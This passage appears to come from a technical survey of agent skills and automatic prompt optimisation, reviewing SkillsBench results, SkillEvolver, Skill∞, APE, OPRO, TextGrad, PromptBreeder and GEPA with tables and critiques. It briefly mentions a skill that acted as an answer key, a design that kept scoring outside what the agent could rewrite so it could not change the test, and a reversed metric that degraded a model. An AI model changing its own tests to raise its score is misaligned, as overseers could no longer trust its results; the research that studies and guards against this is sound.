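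Researchers disagree about how general the skills are. Li and colleagues required contributors to write skills for a whole class of problems, independently of the benchmark, and rejected skills that gave away a solution. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that the skills still fit the tasks too closely. One task is to find the days on which a set of river gauges recorded flooding. Its three skills provide instructions for downloading the water levels, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which together are almost a solution.

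### Skills that agents write beforehand

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write the skills themselves. In the first session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it using Anthropic's guide to writing skills. It had instructions not to solve the task. In the second session, an agent attempted the task with only those skills.

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills written by people |
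|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents' own skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Even if the few missing runs had all succeeded, they would have added only about 1 point to the first two results and 3 to the last.

Li and colleagues read some of the traces to find out why, and found four patterns:

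- **Unused skills.** In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills.
- **Lost working time.** In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial. On a task about converting a 3D scene, writing the skill used up the run before the agent had produced the required file.
- **Confident errors.** One skill stated that a 3D scan used millimetres and included a script that converted the units. The agent ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.
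- **A leaked answer.** The clearest success came from a skill that listed the very components to fix and the items the test would check, so it worked as an answer key for that one task.

These patterns don't fully explain the drop. A skill that the agent never opens should barely change the score, yet Codex and Gemini CLI lost the most. The traces came from tasks with unusually large differences, so they may not represent the other tasks. The millimetre example is also weaker than it looks, because the benchmark's maintainers changed the test ten days later to accept that reading of the scan too.

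Other experiments found less harm but no clear benefit. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 42.9% with skills it had written itself and 45.5% without skills. In these experiments, the agent writes a skill from what it believes about a task before trying the task. An agent that already knows the right procedure could follow it without a skill, and if the agent is wrong, the skill makes the mistake look like established advice.

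### Finding the right skill among thousands

Even a good skill is useless if the agent doesn't load it. Liu and colleagues tested this on an earlier version of SkillsBench with a pool of 34,198 public skills. They made the conditions more realistic step by step, and the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6 fell each time:

| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The agent must load all the human-written skills for the task | 55.4% |
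| The agent chooses which of them to load | 51.2% |
| Irrelevant skills are mixed in | 43.5% |
| The agent searches the whole pool, which includes the right skills | 40.1% |
| The agent searches the pool without the right skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Part of the problem was that Claude loaded all the relevant skills in only 49% of runs when they were supplied directly, and in 31% when irrelevant ones were mixed in. Finding the skills was also a problem, as the best search method placed only 65.5% of the relevant ones among its first five results. Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower when the pool lacked the right skills than when they had no skills at all. They loaded unsuitable skills more often than Claude did and probably wasted effort on them.

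Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having the agent attempt the task, judge which skills had been useful, and combine them into new ones before a final attempt. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the right skills were in the pool, but did not help when they were missing (38.4% before, 37.9% after). Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even with the right skills in the pool. The agent had no access to the test while it revised the skills, so it could easily misjudge them.

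### Revising skills against scored trials

An agent can instead write a skill, try it on practice tasks scored by a program, and revise it based on the results. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6. Four fresh agents try the practice task with different strategies, and the main agent compares the runs that passed with those that failed. The first version of the skills scored 48.2% on 83 SkillsBench tasks, which rose to 56.9% after one round of revision. Human-written skills scored 43.6%.

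The revision fixed problems that a skill's author could hardly notice by rereading it. One skill for removing names from research papers described the right approach but left out a script it needed. Another, for planning a robot's household chores, had correct instructions but a description that didn't prompt agents to load it. Rewriting only the description raised the success rate from zero to five out of five.

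A rival method used the same practice tasks, but had other copies of the model design and grade its trials instead of using the real test. It scored 33.9%, close to the 29.9% the agent scored without skills. The gap between the rival and SkillEvolver is partly artificial, because Zhang and colleagues did not run SkillEvolver on 20 tasks that the agent already solved. They credited it with the agent's existing success rate on those tasks, where the rival often did badly.

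In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second level. At the first level, an agent improves the skill for one kind of task by running the current skill, reading the traces and writing one or two new versions. For each new version, it records the problem it saw, the change it made, the effect it expects and a result that would prove it wrong. A program then scores the new versions. The agent may write at most four versions of each skill.

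A separate session of the model also reviews each version. It sees both versions and the evidence, but not the agent's reasoning. It rejects a version that makes no substantive change, that agents never load, or that doesn't work as written. If such a version scores higher, the gain is probably due to luck.

One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as files. The initial skill contained only general advice, and all its test runs failed. In the practice traces, each part was correct by itself, but files combining several parts put some in the wrong place. The agent added a script that calculated the positions correctly, and the new skill passed all five test runs.

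The second level improves the procedure for revising skills. This procedure is itself a skill, which Tao and colleagues call the meta-skill, so the agent can revise it in the same way. The score of a meta-skill *m* is the average gain of the skills it helps to produce:

*S*(*m*) = mean over *q* of [*S*(final skill for *q*) − *S*(initial skill for *q*)]

where each *q* is one skill to be improved. While revising the meta-skill, the agent noticed that it had accepted two new versions of a skill in a row although the same check kept failing. It therefore added a rule that a version which merely ties with the old one needs evidence of progress in its trace. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 0.83. Later, the agent chose 54% of tied versions with the revised meta-skill, compared with 83% under the original.

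Tao and colleagues tested the finished skills on the same 83 tasks, with GPT-6 Luna in every condition:

| Source of the skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The agent, unaided | 42.9% |
| No skills | 45.5% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with the original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with the revised meta-skill | 60.7% |

Most of the improvement came from revising skills against scored trials, which raised the pass rate 13 points above that of unaided skills. The second level added another 4.8 points. Skill∞ also beat human-written skills by 5.3 points with a different model and by 3.6 points with a different scaffold.

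Skill∞ led human-written skills by 4.3 points overall, but about 3 of those points came from the five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92% against 40%. Human-written skills did better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science and finance.

Pass rates from different papers are not comparable, even for the same kind of skill. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that some SkillsBench tasks, instructions and skills have changed between versions. The papers also use different models, which is why human-written skills score 43.6% in one and 56.4% in another.

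### How close practice was to the test

Skill∞ used the practice tasks from SkillEvolver. For each test task, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had generated a practice version with different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject area. They also blocked the agent from opening the test versions. A skill that only contained a memorised answer would therefore fail.

The practice and test versions are still very similar, with the same test format and the same required form of output. The original meta-skill in Skill∞ instructs the agent to read the practice task's tests, and its reference solution if necessary, so the agent can learn exactly which details the tests check. The people who wrote skills for SkillsBench were supposed to work independently of its tasks. Skill∞'s lead therefore shows that an agent can prepare very well for a kind of task it has practised, but not that it writes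 better general guidance than an expert. If Liu and colleagues are right that the human-written skills also fit the tasks closely, the comparison is fairer than it seems. A 3D-scene task also appears to have been used both to improve the meta-skill and in the final test, though one task could change the result only slightly.

Practice can also teach the wrong rule when the test differs from the practice task more than usual. One SkillEvolver agent practised on a medical form and learned to leave a field empty if the instructions didn't mention it. The test was a court form on which some boxes need a "no" by default. The agent had completed the court form in all four attempts without a skill, but it failed all five attempts with the skill it learned from practice. A second round of practice on the medical form strengthened the rule.

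*SkillEvolBench* (2026) tests transfer more strictly. It groups 180 tasks into families of six that share an underlying procedure. Three tasks in each family let the agent develop a skill, and the other three test it in a new setting, with a tempting shortcut available, and in combination with other skills.

### The tasks and verifiers behind the gains

Tao and colleagues note that both levels of their method depend on automatic verifiers. Tests are used to score ordinary skills, and the score of the meta-skill, the procedure for writing skills, is calculated from those scores. An error in a test can therefore spread to a skill and then to the meta-skill. The researchers also kept the scoring outside the part of the system that the agent could rewrite, so that the agent couldn't raise its score by changing the test.

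People did most of the work of making those tests reliable. SkillsBench kept 87 of the 400 tasks proposed by 142 contributors. Each needed instructions written by a person, a reference solution that passes the test, and a review by a maintainer lasting at least half an hour. An automatic process produced the practice versions, but it copied the structure of the tasks and tests that people had designed.

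## How algorithms search for better prompts

SkillEvolver and Skill∞ improve skills by scoring each new version on practice tasks. Prompt optimisers do the same with an agent's instructions. Early ones searched for a single sentence to add to a question, while recent ones can rewrite every prompt in a program that calls a model several times.

### The problem in symbols

Suppose the shop from the delivery-date example wants instructions that make its repair agent succeed as often as possible. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set out this kind of problem formally. With the model's weights fixed, the aim is to find the prompts *Π* that maximise

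E[*μ*(*Φ*(*x*; *Π*, *Θ*), *m*)]

using no more than *B* rollouts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| *Φ* | The whole system of model calls, tools and connecting code | The repair agent |
| *Π* | All the prompts in the system | The agent's standing instructions |
| *Θ* | The model's weights | Fixed |
| *x* | The input for one task | A faulty program and a request to fix it |
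| *m* | The information needed to score the result | The tests |
| *μ* | The metric, which gives a score from 0 to 1 | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
| E | The average over all the tasks the system might meet | All future repairs |
| *B* | The limit on rollouts | For example, 1,000 attempts |

This average includes repairs the shop hasn't seen yet, so the optimiser has to estimate it from a sample. If a prompt succeeds on 70% of all repairs, its measured score on 50 of them will typically be off by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 rollouts, the shop can try 20 prompts on 50 repairs each, or measure 5 prompts more accurately on 200 repairs each. Gao, Wang and colleagues found in *p1* (2026) that optimisation tends to fail when chance differences between responses affect the scores more than the choice of prompt does.

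Developers train a model's weights with gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to nudge each weight, so a training program can adjust billions of them at once. Words are discrete, so a program can replace "check" with "verify" but can't move a small step from one towards the other. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

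Someone with full access to a model can compute gradients for the numbers that represent a prompt inside it. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* that this takes more computation as models grow, and that companies offering models over the internet may not provide the access it requires. Most optimisers therefore have a language model write complete new prompts, which a program then tests. They differ mainly in what information they give the model.

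### Generating prompts and keeping the best

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a method by Zhou and colleagues, uses a model to infer possible instructions from examples of a task. Given "parcel → parcels" and "box → boxes", the model might generate "Write the plural" and "Add an ending to the word". A program then tests each instruction on other examples and counts the correct outputs. To save rollouts, it can test all the candidates on a few examples first, then test only the promising ones on more.

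With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, APE's instructions worked at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 small language tasks. The average score over the middle half of the results was 0.81 for APE's instructions and 0.75 for the human-written ones.

Zhou and colleagues also had the model write variations on the best candidates and tested those. The candidates improved overall, but the top one usually stayed the same, so APE skips this step by default. For each variation, they gave the model only the wording of a good prompt, with no record of where that prompt had failed.

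### Showing the model earlier scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Optimization by Prompting (OPRO). A language model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, plus three example problems, and writes a new instruction intended to score higher. It does this eight times per round, a program scores the results, and the next round starts with the updated list. The list runs from worst to best, which worked better than the reverse order, perhaps because models tend to imitate what comes last in the prompt.

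Language models can follow a trend in such a list. Yang and colleagues tested this by having models search for two numbers that minimised an error. When the error fell as the guesses went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next. The method worked less well on larger problems. In a search for the shortest route through 50 points, GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the best route, and GPT-3.5's were 133% longer.

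Yang and colleagues then used OPRO to find instructions for GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Instruction | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 56.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| A longer step-by-step phrase found by APE | 58.8% | 65.6% |
| The best instruction found by OPRO | 80.2% | 68.5% |

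The best-scoring instruction for PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The scores Yang and colleagues reported are slightly optimistic, because they come from whichever instruction did best on the test.

Wording mattered much more for PaLM 2-L than for text-bison. PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, so the phrase was placed at the start of its answer. Small changes in wording could have large effects. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%, although it combines the ideas of two phrases that scored 71.8% and 60.5%. The best wording also depends on the model. The phrase from APE did much worse than "Let's think step by step" with one model and slightly better with the other.

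OPRO also needs many rollouts. Yang and colleagues scored each instruction on about 260 problems, so a full run of 200 rounds could require about 420,000 scored answers. Much shorter runs can be enough. In one run, "Let's do the math!" appeared in round 6 and had a training score only 2 points below the run's best instruction, which appeared in round 107.

### Using written criticism

A list of scores doesn't show why a prompt failed. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that has the model study the errors. It runs a prompt on 64 training examples and shows the model four of the mistakes at a time. The model describes what in the prompt could have caused them, then edits the prompt to fix the problem. If the prompt is "Is this comment hate speech?", a criticism might be that the prompt doesn't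 explain how to treat quoted insults.

Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a gradient because it indicates how the prompt should change. ProTeGi produces many edits this way, along with paraphrases of them, and keeps the four most promising prompts for the next round. Keeping several candidates at each step is called beam search.

Testing every candidate on all the data would be expensive, so the method decides after each small test which candidate to test next. This resembles the problem of a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. One rule that Pryzant and colleagues used picks the prompt *p* with the highest value of

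*Q*(*p*) + *c*√(log *t* / *N*(*p*))

where *Q*(*p*) is the prompt's average score so far, *N*(*p*) is the number of examples it has been tested on, *t* is the number of testing rounds, and *c* sets how much the rule favours untested prompts. Suppose that *t* = 20 and *c* = 0.5. A prompt with a score of 0.80 on 40 examples gets 0.80 + 0.14 = 0.94, while a prompt with 0.70 on 5 examples gets 0.70 + 0.39 = 1.09. The rule tests the second prompt next, because its true quality is still very uncertain.

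On four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and sarcasm, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. It beat an APE-style search with the same number of candidates by 3.9%. Pryzant and colleagues reported the best test score among the final prompts, so the gains again look somewhat larger than a user could expect.

ProTeGi criticises one prompt. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the idea to chains of model calls by passing criticism backwards from the final result. Suppose a prompt *p* leads to an answer *y*, which receives an evaluation *e*. A model *M* then writes

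*c*₁ = *M*(*y*, *e*), a criticism of the answer,

*c*₂ = *M*(*p*, *y*, *c*₁), a criticism of the prompt, and

*p*′ = *M*(*p*, *c*₂), a revised prompt.

In a longer chain, the criticism passes through each step in turn, which adds at most one model call per connection. This imitates backpropagation, which computes gradients in a neural network layer by layer. TextGrad can also revise a single answer instead of a prompt, which is a form of self-reflection.

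Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the criticisms and GPT-3.5 to answer the questions. Over twelve rounds with three examples each, they kept a new prompt only if it scored higher on a separate validation set. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting test. The original GSM8K prompt included instructions to think step by step and use a certain answer format. The new one added instructions to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and check each calculation.

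Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe "gradient" as a metaphor, and it is a loose one. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran this kind of optimiser with deliberately wrong reference answers. A real gradient computed from wrong answers would push a model towards mistakes, but accuracy in these runs did not fall significantly on any of three sets of questions. The experiment could reliably detect only large drops, however.

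Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly improves the model's general habits. It may add instructions to reason in steps, avoid answering "unknown" or keep the answer short enough to fit a length limit. The optimiser can find such advice without having the right answer to any particular question. But on a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the reference answers altogether and used each new prompt without testing it first.

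### Evolving the instructions that change prompts

In all these methods, people write the instruction that tells the model how to produce a new prompt. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let that instruction change too. PromptBreeder keeps a population of 50 units, each of which contains prompts for the task and a mutation prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." If *P* is a task prompt, *M* is its mutation prompt and *H* is a fixed instruction for improving mutation prompts, then

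*P*′ = LLM(*M* + *P*) and *M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*)

where the plus sign means joining two texts and LLM is the language model.

PromptBreeder repeatedly picks two units, each containing task prompts and a mutation prompt that rewrites them, and scores both units on 100 random training questions. A changed copy of the winner replaces the loser. A useful mutation prompt tends to survive because it produces task prompts that win. After 20 to 30 generations, PromptBreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, compared with 80.2% for OPRO. Its winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which few people would have thought to try. On a hate-speech test, PromptBreeder raised accuracy from 80% to 89% with two long prompts.

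Fernando and colleagues had less success than Yang and colleagues when they showed the model each prompt's score. In their early experiments, the model copied prompts from the list without using the scores. They got more varied proposals by listing the prompts from worst to best but telling the model they were listed from best to worst, which made it less likely to imitate the last prompt.

To start PromptBreeder, people still had to write the task description, the first mutation prompts, a set of general thinking tips and the instruction *H*, which never changes. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) removed this fixed top layer. Its prompt agent, a model that rewrites other agents' prompts, also improves its own prompt.

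SePO works in two stages. In the first, the prompt agent rewrites its own prompt, and a program scores each version by how much it helps the agent improve other agents' prompts on several kinds of task. In the second, the agent uses the best version, unchanged, to optimise the prompt for the target task. Tao and colleagues call the first stage pre-training, although it changes no weights.

Both stages keep an archive of earlier prompts and choose one to build on in each attempt. Prompts with high scores are more likely to be chosen, but each new version made from a prompt lowers its chances, so the search keeps returning to less explored ones. The results are averages over five tests, including mathematics, visual puzzles and programming:

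| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A hand-written prompt to think step by step | 71.9% |
| SePO, always building on the latest prompt | 72.6% |
| SePO with a hand-written prompt agent | 74.9% |
| Full SePO | 76.4% |

The archive added 3.7 points, while letting the prompt agent rewrite its own prompt added 1.4. The agent also raised accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles from 96.95% to 99.90% without having practised on them. Tao and colleagues argue that this shows it learned a general skill, but the hand-written prompt agent reached 99.95%, so the Sudoku result is not evidence of a learned skill.

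### Programs with several prompts

An agent may use one prompt to write a search query, another to summarise the results and a third to answer the question. Changing one prompt can affect how well the others work. In 2023, Omar Khattab and colleagues released DSPy, a software package for programs that combine prompts in this way. The developer describes each step's inputs and outputs, and an optimiser works out the prompts.

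One of DSPy's optimisers searches for good worked examples instead of better instructions. It runs the program on training tasks, saves the traces of successful runs, and tries random selections of them as examples in the prompt. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments, eight such examples raised GPT-3.5's GSM8K score to 81.1%, the same score as with TextGrad's new instructions. Using both gave 82.1%.

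MIPROv2, an optimiser that Krista Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses instructions and examples together. The version that Agrawal and colleagues tested prepares 18 possible instructions and 18 sets of examples. If each step of a program can use any of these, a one-step program has 18 × 18 = 324 combinations and a two-step program has about 105,000. MIPROv2 can test only a small fraction of them, so it uses Bayesian optimisation to estimate from the scores so far which choices tend to do well, and concentrates further tests on those.

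MIPROv2 mainly uses one score for the whole program. If the final answer is wrong, that score doesn't show whether the search query, the summary or the last step caused the error.

### GEPA's loop

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines written criticism with a population of prompts. It uses the traces to identify which step failed. One of its test programs answers HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The program searches with the original question, summarises the results, writes a second query for the missing facts, and then answers.

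The developer supplies this program with simple starting prompts and a set of training tasks. GEPA keeps some tasks for feedback and others as a validation set, which it uses only to score and compare prompts. It starts with one candidate, the original program, and scores it on the whole validation set. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool.
2. Choose one of its prompts to change, taking each in turn.
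3. Run the candidate on three feedback tasks and record the traces.
4. Use a feedback function to turn each result into a score and a written explanation.
5. Have a model read the current prompt, the traces and the explanations, and write a new prompt.
6. Run the changed program on the same three tasks. If the average score has not improved, discard the change.
7. If it has improved, score the new program on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

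When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

When a program fails to compile, the feedback function's explanation includes the compiler's error message. For HotpotQA, it lists the relevant pages still missing after each search, so if the second search missed a page, the model can trace the failure to that search's query.

In the fifth step, GEPA instructs the model to look for facts about the task that the agent may not know later, and for strategies that would work on other tasks. This step resembles Reflexion, except that GEPA writes instructions for all tasks and tests them before keeping them.

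The test on three tasks uses few rollouts but is unreliable. If the old and new prompts each succeed half the time on every task, the new one will still score higher on three tasks in about 34% of cases. The validation set then gives a more accurate result but requires many more rollouts. The HotpotQA validation set has 300 tasks, so each change that passes the first test uses 306 rollouts in all. GEPA used 6,871 rollouts with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, which is enough for at most 21 such changes. GEPA therefore uses most of its rollouts to compare prompts and only a small share to learn how to improve them.

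### Choosing a candidate by hand

In the first step, GEPA chooses among candidates by looking at which ones do best on individual validation tasks. Always choosing the candidate with the highest average score often leaves the search stuck, because the optimiser keeps revising one good prompt and never explores a different approach.

Suppose there are three candidates and three tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
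|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

GEPA first finds the best candidates for each task. Candidate A is best on task 1, B and C tie for best on task 2, and B is best on task 3.

GEPA then removes every candidate that another one dominates. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. B matches C on the first two tasks and beats it on the third, so GEPA removes C. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The remaining candidates form a Pareto frontier.

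Finally, GEPA counts the tasks on which each remaining candidate has the best score. A has the best score on one task and B on two, so GEPA chooses A with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 and B with probability 2/3.

A and C have the same average, but the search keeps A and drops C because A solves a task that B doesn't. A's prompt may contain a useful instruction that B's lacks. If the search always built on B, it would have to rediscover that instruction. A revised version of A might still solve task 1 and also solve the other two. C solves nothing that B doesn't already solve, so building on it is less likely to add anything.

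Candidate A could also have solved task 1 by luck, since a score from a single run is noisy. With 300 validation tasks, a candidate will often do best on a few by chance, so GEPA may remove few candidates. The selection probabilities limit the harm, because GEPA seldom chooses a candidate that leads on only a few tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's selection rule with two others, using Qwen3 8B on four tests. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best candidate and 5.1 for a beam search that kept four candidates. On one of the tests, always building on the best candidate produced a prompt that scored 6.5 points below the original.

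GEPA can also combine two candidates when each has the better version of a different prompt. This option, Merge, raised the average for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 65.2% to 66.4%, but lowered it for Qwen3 8B from 54.9% to 52.4%. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they used Merge at the wrong times with Qwen3 8B, since it should help most after the candidates have developed in different directions.

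### A prompt before and after

The prompt for the second search in the HotpotQA program began as one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It listed the inputs and the output but not the purpose of the query.

GEPA's version of the prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini is about a page long. The first search used the original question, and the prompt instructs the model to write a second query that finds pages the first search missed. The query should not rephrase the question or repeat facts from the summary. According to the prompt, the missing page is often about something broader that the summary mentions in passing. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". If the summary describes a song and the question asks about the album, the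 query should look for the album.

Such a prompt contains much more than the general advice that Melcer and colleagues observed, because it describes the agent's place in a larger program and a typical way to fail at that step. The Madeira example probably came from a training question, but the rule it illustrates applies to many other questions. The new prompt, together with changes to the program's other prompts, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on new HotpotQA questions from 38% to 69%.

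### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require searching for several Wikipedia pages, and IFBench tests whether a model follows exact rules about its output. In PUPA, a trusted model gets help from an outside model while revealing as little private information as possible. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math consist of mathematics problems.

The GEPA paper also compares GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), using Qwen3 8B. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that runs the program several times on the same task and makes the actions in the more successful runs more likely. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each test.

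| Test, with Qwen3 8B | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Rollouts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3% | 43.3% | 55.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9% | 35.9% | 36.2% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3% | 38.7% | 47.3% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 46.6% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
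| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 3,936 |

GEPA scored about 6 percentage points higher than GRPO on average and won on five of the six tests. Agrawal and colleagues report that it did so with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA kept searching after that, because the best prompt can be identified only once the search ends. In total, GEPA used about 6 times fewer rollouts than GRPO on average, and between 3 and 13 times fewer on individual tests.

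GEPA also had more information to learn from. GRPO received only a score for each run, while GEPA's feedback for HotpotQA and HoVer named the pages the program had missed. GEPA's leads were largest on those two tests, at 19 and 14 points. GRPO won on AIME-2025, perhaps because better instructions can do little for a model that makes mistakes in its reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings for GRPO, but many reinforcement-learning projects use far more than 24,000 rollouts, so GRPO might have improved further with more rollouts.

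They did not test GRPO on GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights are not public. There, they compared GEPA with other prompt optimisers:

| Test, with GPT-4.1 Mini | Original prompts | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0% | 58.0% | 62.3% | 69.0% |
| IFBench | 47.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 52.7% |
| HoVer | 46.3% | 48.3% | 47.7% | 51.7% |
| PUPA | 78.6% | 83.4% | 85.7% | 94.5% |
| AIME-2025 | 49.3% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 59.3% |
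| LiveBench-Math | 58.2% | 61.8% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Average | 53.0% | 58.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

The comparison with TextGrad is fairer than the one with GRPO, because TextGrad had about as many rollouts as GEPA and nearly the same feedback. GEPA's 6-point lead over TextGrad is therefore due more to how it searches and writes prompts. The AIME-2025 result is less certain, because the test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, and Gao and colleagues found no gain from GEPA on it with another small Qwen model.

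GEPA's prompts also worked with a different model. Prompts it developed using Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad achieved when they optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. GEPA's prompts were also up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's, which consisted mostly of worked examples, so they cost less each time the program runs.

### What GEPA needs from people

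Before GEPA could start, people had to supply a seed prompt, a program divided into steps, and example tasks for feedback and validation. The seed prompt can be a single line, as in the HotpotQA program, but the examples took more work. HotpotQA provided 150 tasks for feedback and 300 for validation, all with known answers, while AIME provided 45 of each from earlier contests.

The third input is the metric. The PUPA score combines helpfulness with leakage of private information, so people had to decide how to weigh one against the other. The fourth is the feedback function, which requires someone to know what information would explain a failure. GEPA can also use explanations that people write for individual examples where no program could produce them.

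A feedback function can also supply expert knowledge. In an early experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write code for an unfamiliar AMD chip. When the code failed to compile, the feedback function used the error message to look up relevant sections of the technical manuals. The prompt that GEPA developed from this feedback raised the average use of the chip's parallel computing capacity from 4% to 27%. Because the prompt contained the important parts of the manuals, the agent could work without them.

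GEPA will also make a model worse if the metric rewards failure. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score on AIME problems and had GEPA search for prompts that kept the task's instructions intact but led to wrong answers. GEPA added irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, around the rule for formatting the answer. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the formatting rule instead of replacing it with a number.

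## Whether optimised prompts beat simple ones

In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six tests by 12 points. In 2026 other researchers compared optimisers with their starting prompts, hand-written prompts and plain sampling. Some found large gains, others found none, and in a few cases the optimised prompt was much worse. The outcome depends heavily on what was wrong with the starting prompt.

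### Seventy-two runs on Claude Haiku

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each optimiser three times per task. The six were APE, OPRO, PromptBreeder, a DSPy-style search for worked examples, and two other evolutionary methods. Each run tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions, and the model then answered 100 new questions with the winning prompt. In 49% of the 72 runs, the winning prompt scored lower than the unoptimised one.

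| Task | Unoptimised prompt | Average of six methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, rating answers | 68.0 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Feedback-Bench, written feedback | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| WildBench, requests from real users | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum, summaries | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

All six methods helped on HelpSteer2, so the failure rate on the other tasks must be higher than 49%. If no HelpSteer2 run scored below the original prompt, then 35 of the other 54 runs did, or 65%. But the losses were small, averaging less than a point on each task. When an optimised prompt is about as good as the original, it will score lower in roughly half of all tests by chance.

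HelpSteer2 requires rubric-based ratings in a data format called JSON. Claude Haiku can produce these but answers in ordinary prose by default, and the methods that scored at least 74 all found prompts that asked for the right structure. The other three tasks accept ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps when a model can do what the task requires but doesn't do it unless asked.

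One proposed test of whether to keep optimising a prompt takes ten minutes and costs about $5. A developer generates 10 to 20 prompts, tries them on 20 questions, and optimises further only if the best one beats the original by more than 2 points. This rule separated HelpSteer2 from the other tasks, but there were only four tasks and the researchers already knew the results.

A 2-point lead on 20 questions is also weak evidence. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how far the best of *k* prompts will appear to beat the original when none is really better:

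apparent gain ≈ (*σ* / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

*n* is the number of questions, and *σ* measures how much the difference between two prompts' scores varies from question to question. The lowest *σ* in their first set of experiments was 0.18. With that value, 15 prompts and 20 questions, the formula gives an apparent gain of about 9 points. It tends to overestimate, and *σ* may be lower on Zhang and colleagues' tasks, but useless prompts could still easily pass a 2-point threshold.

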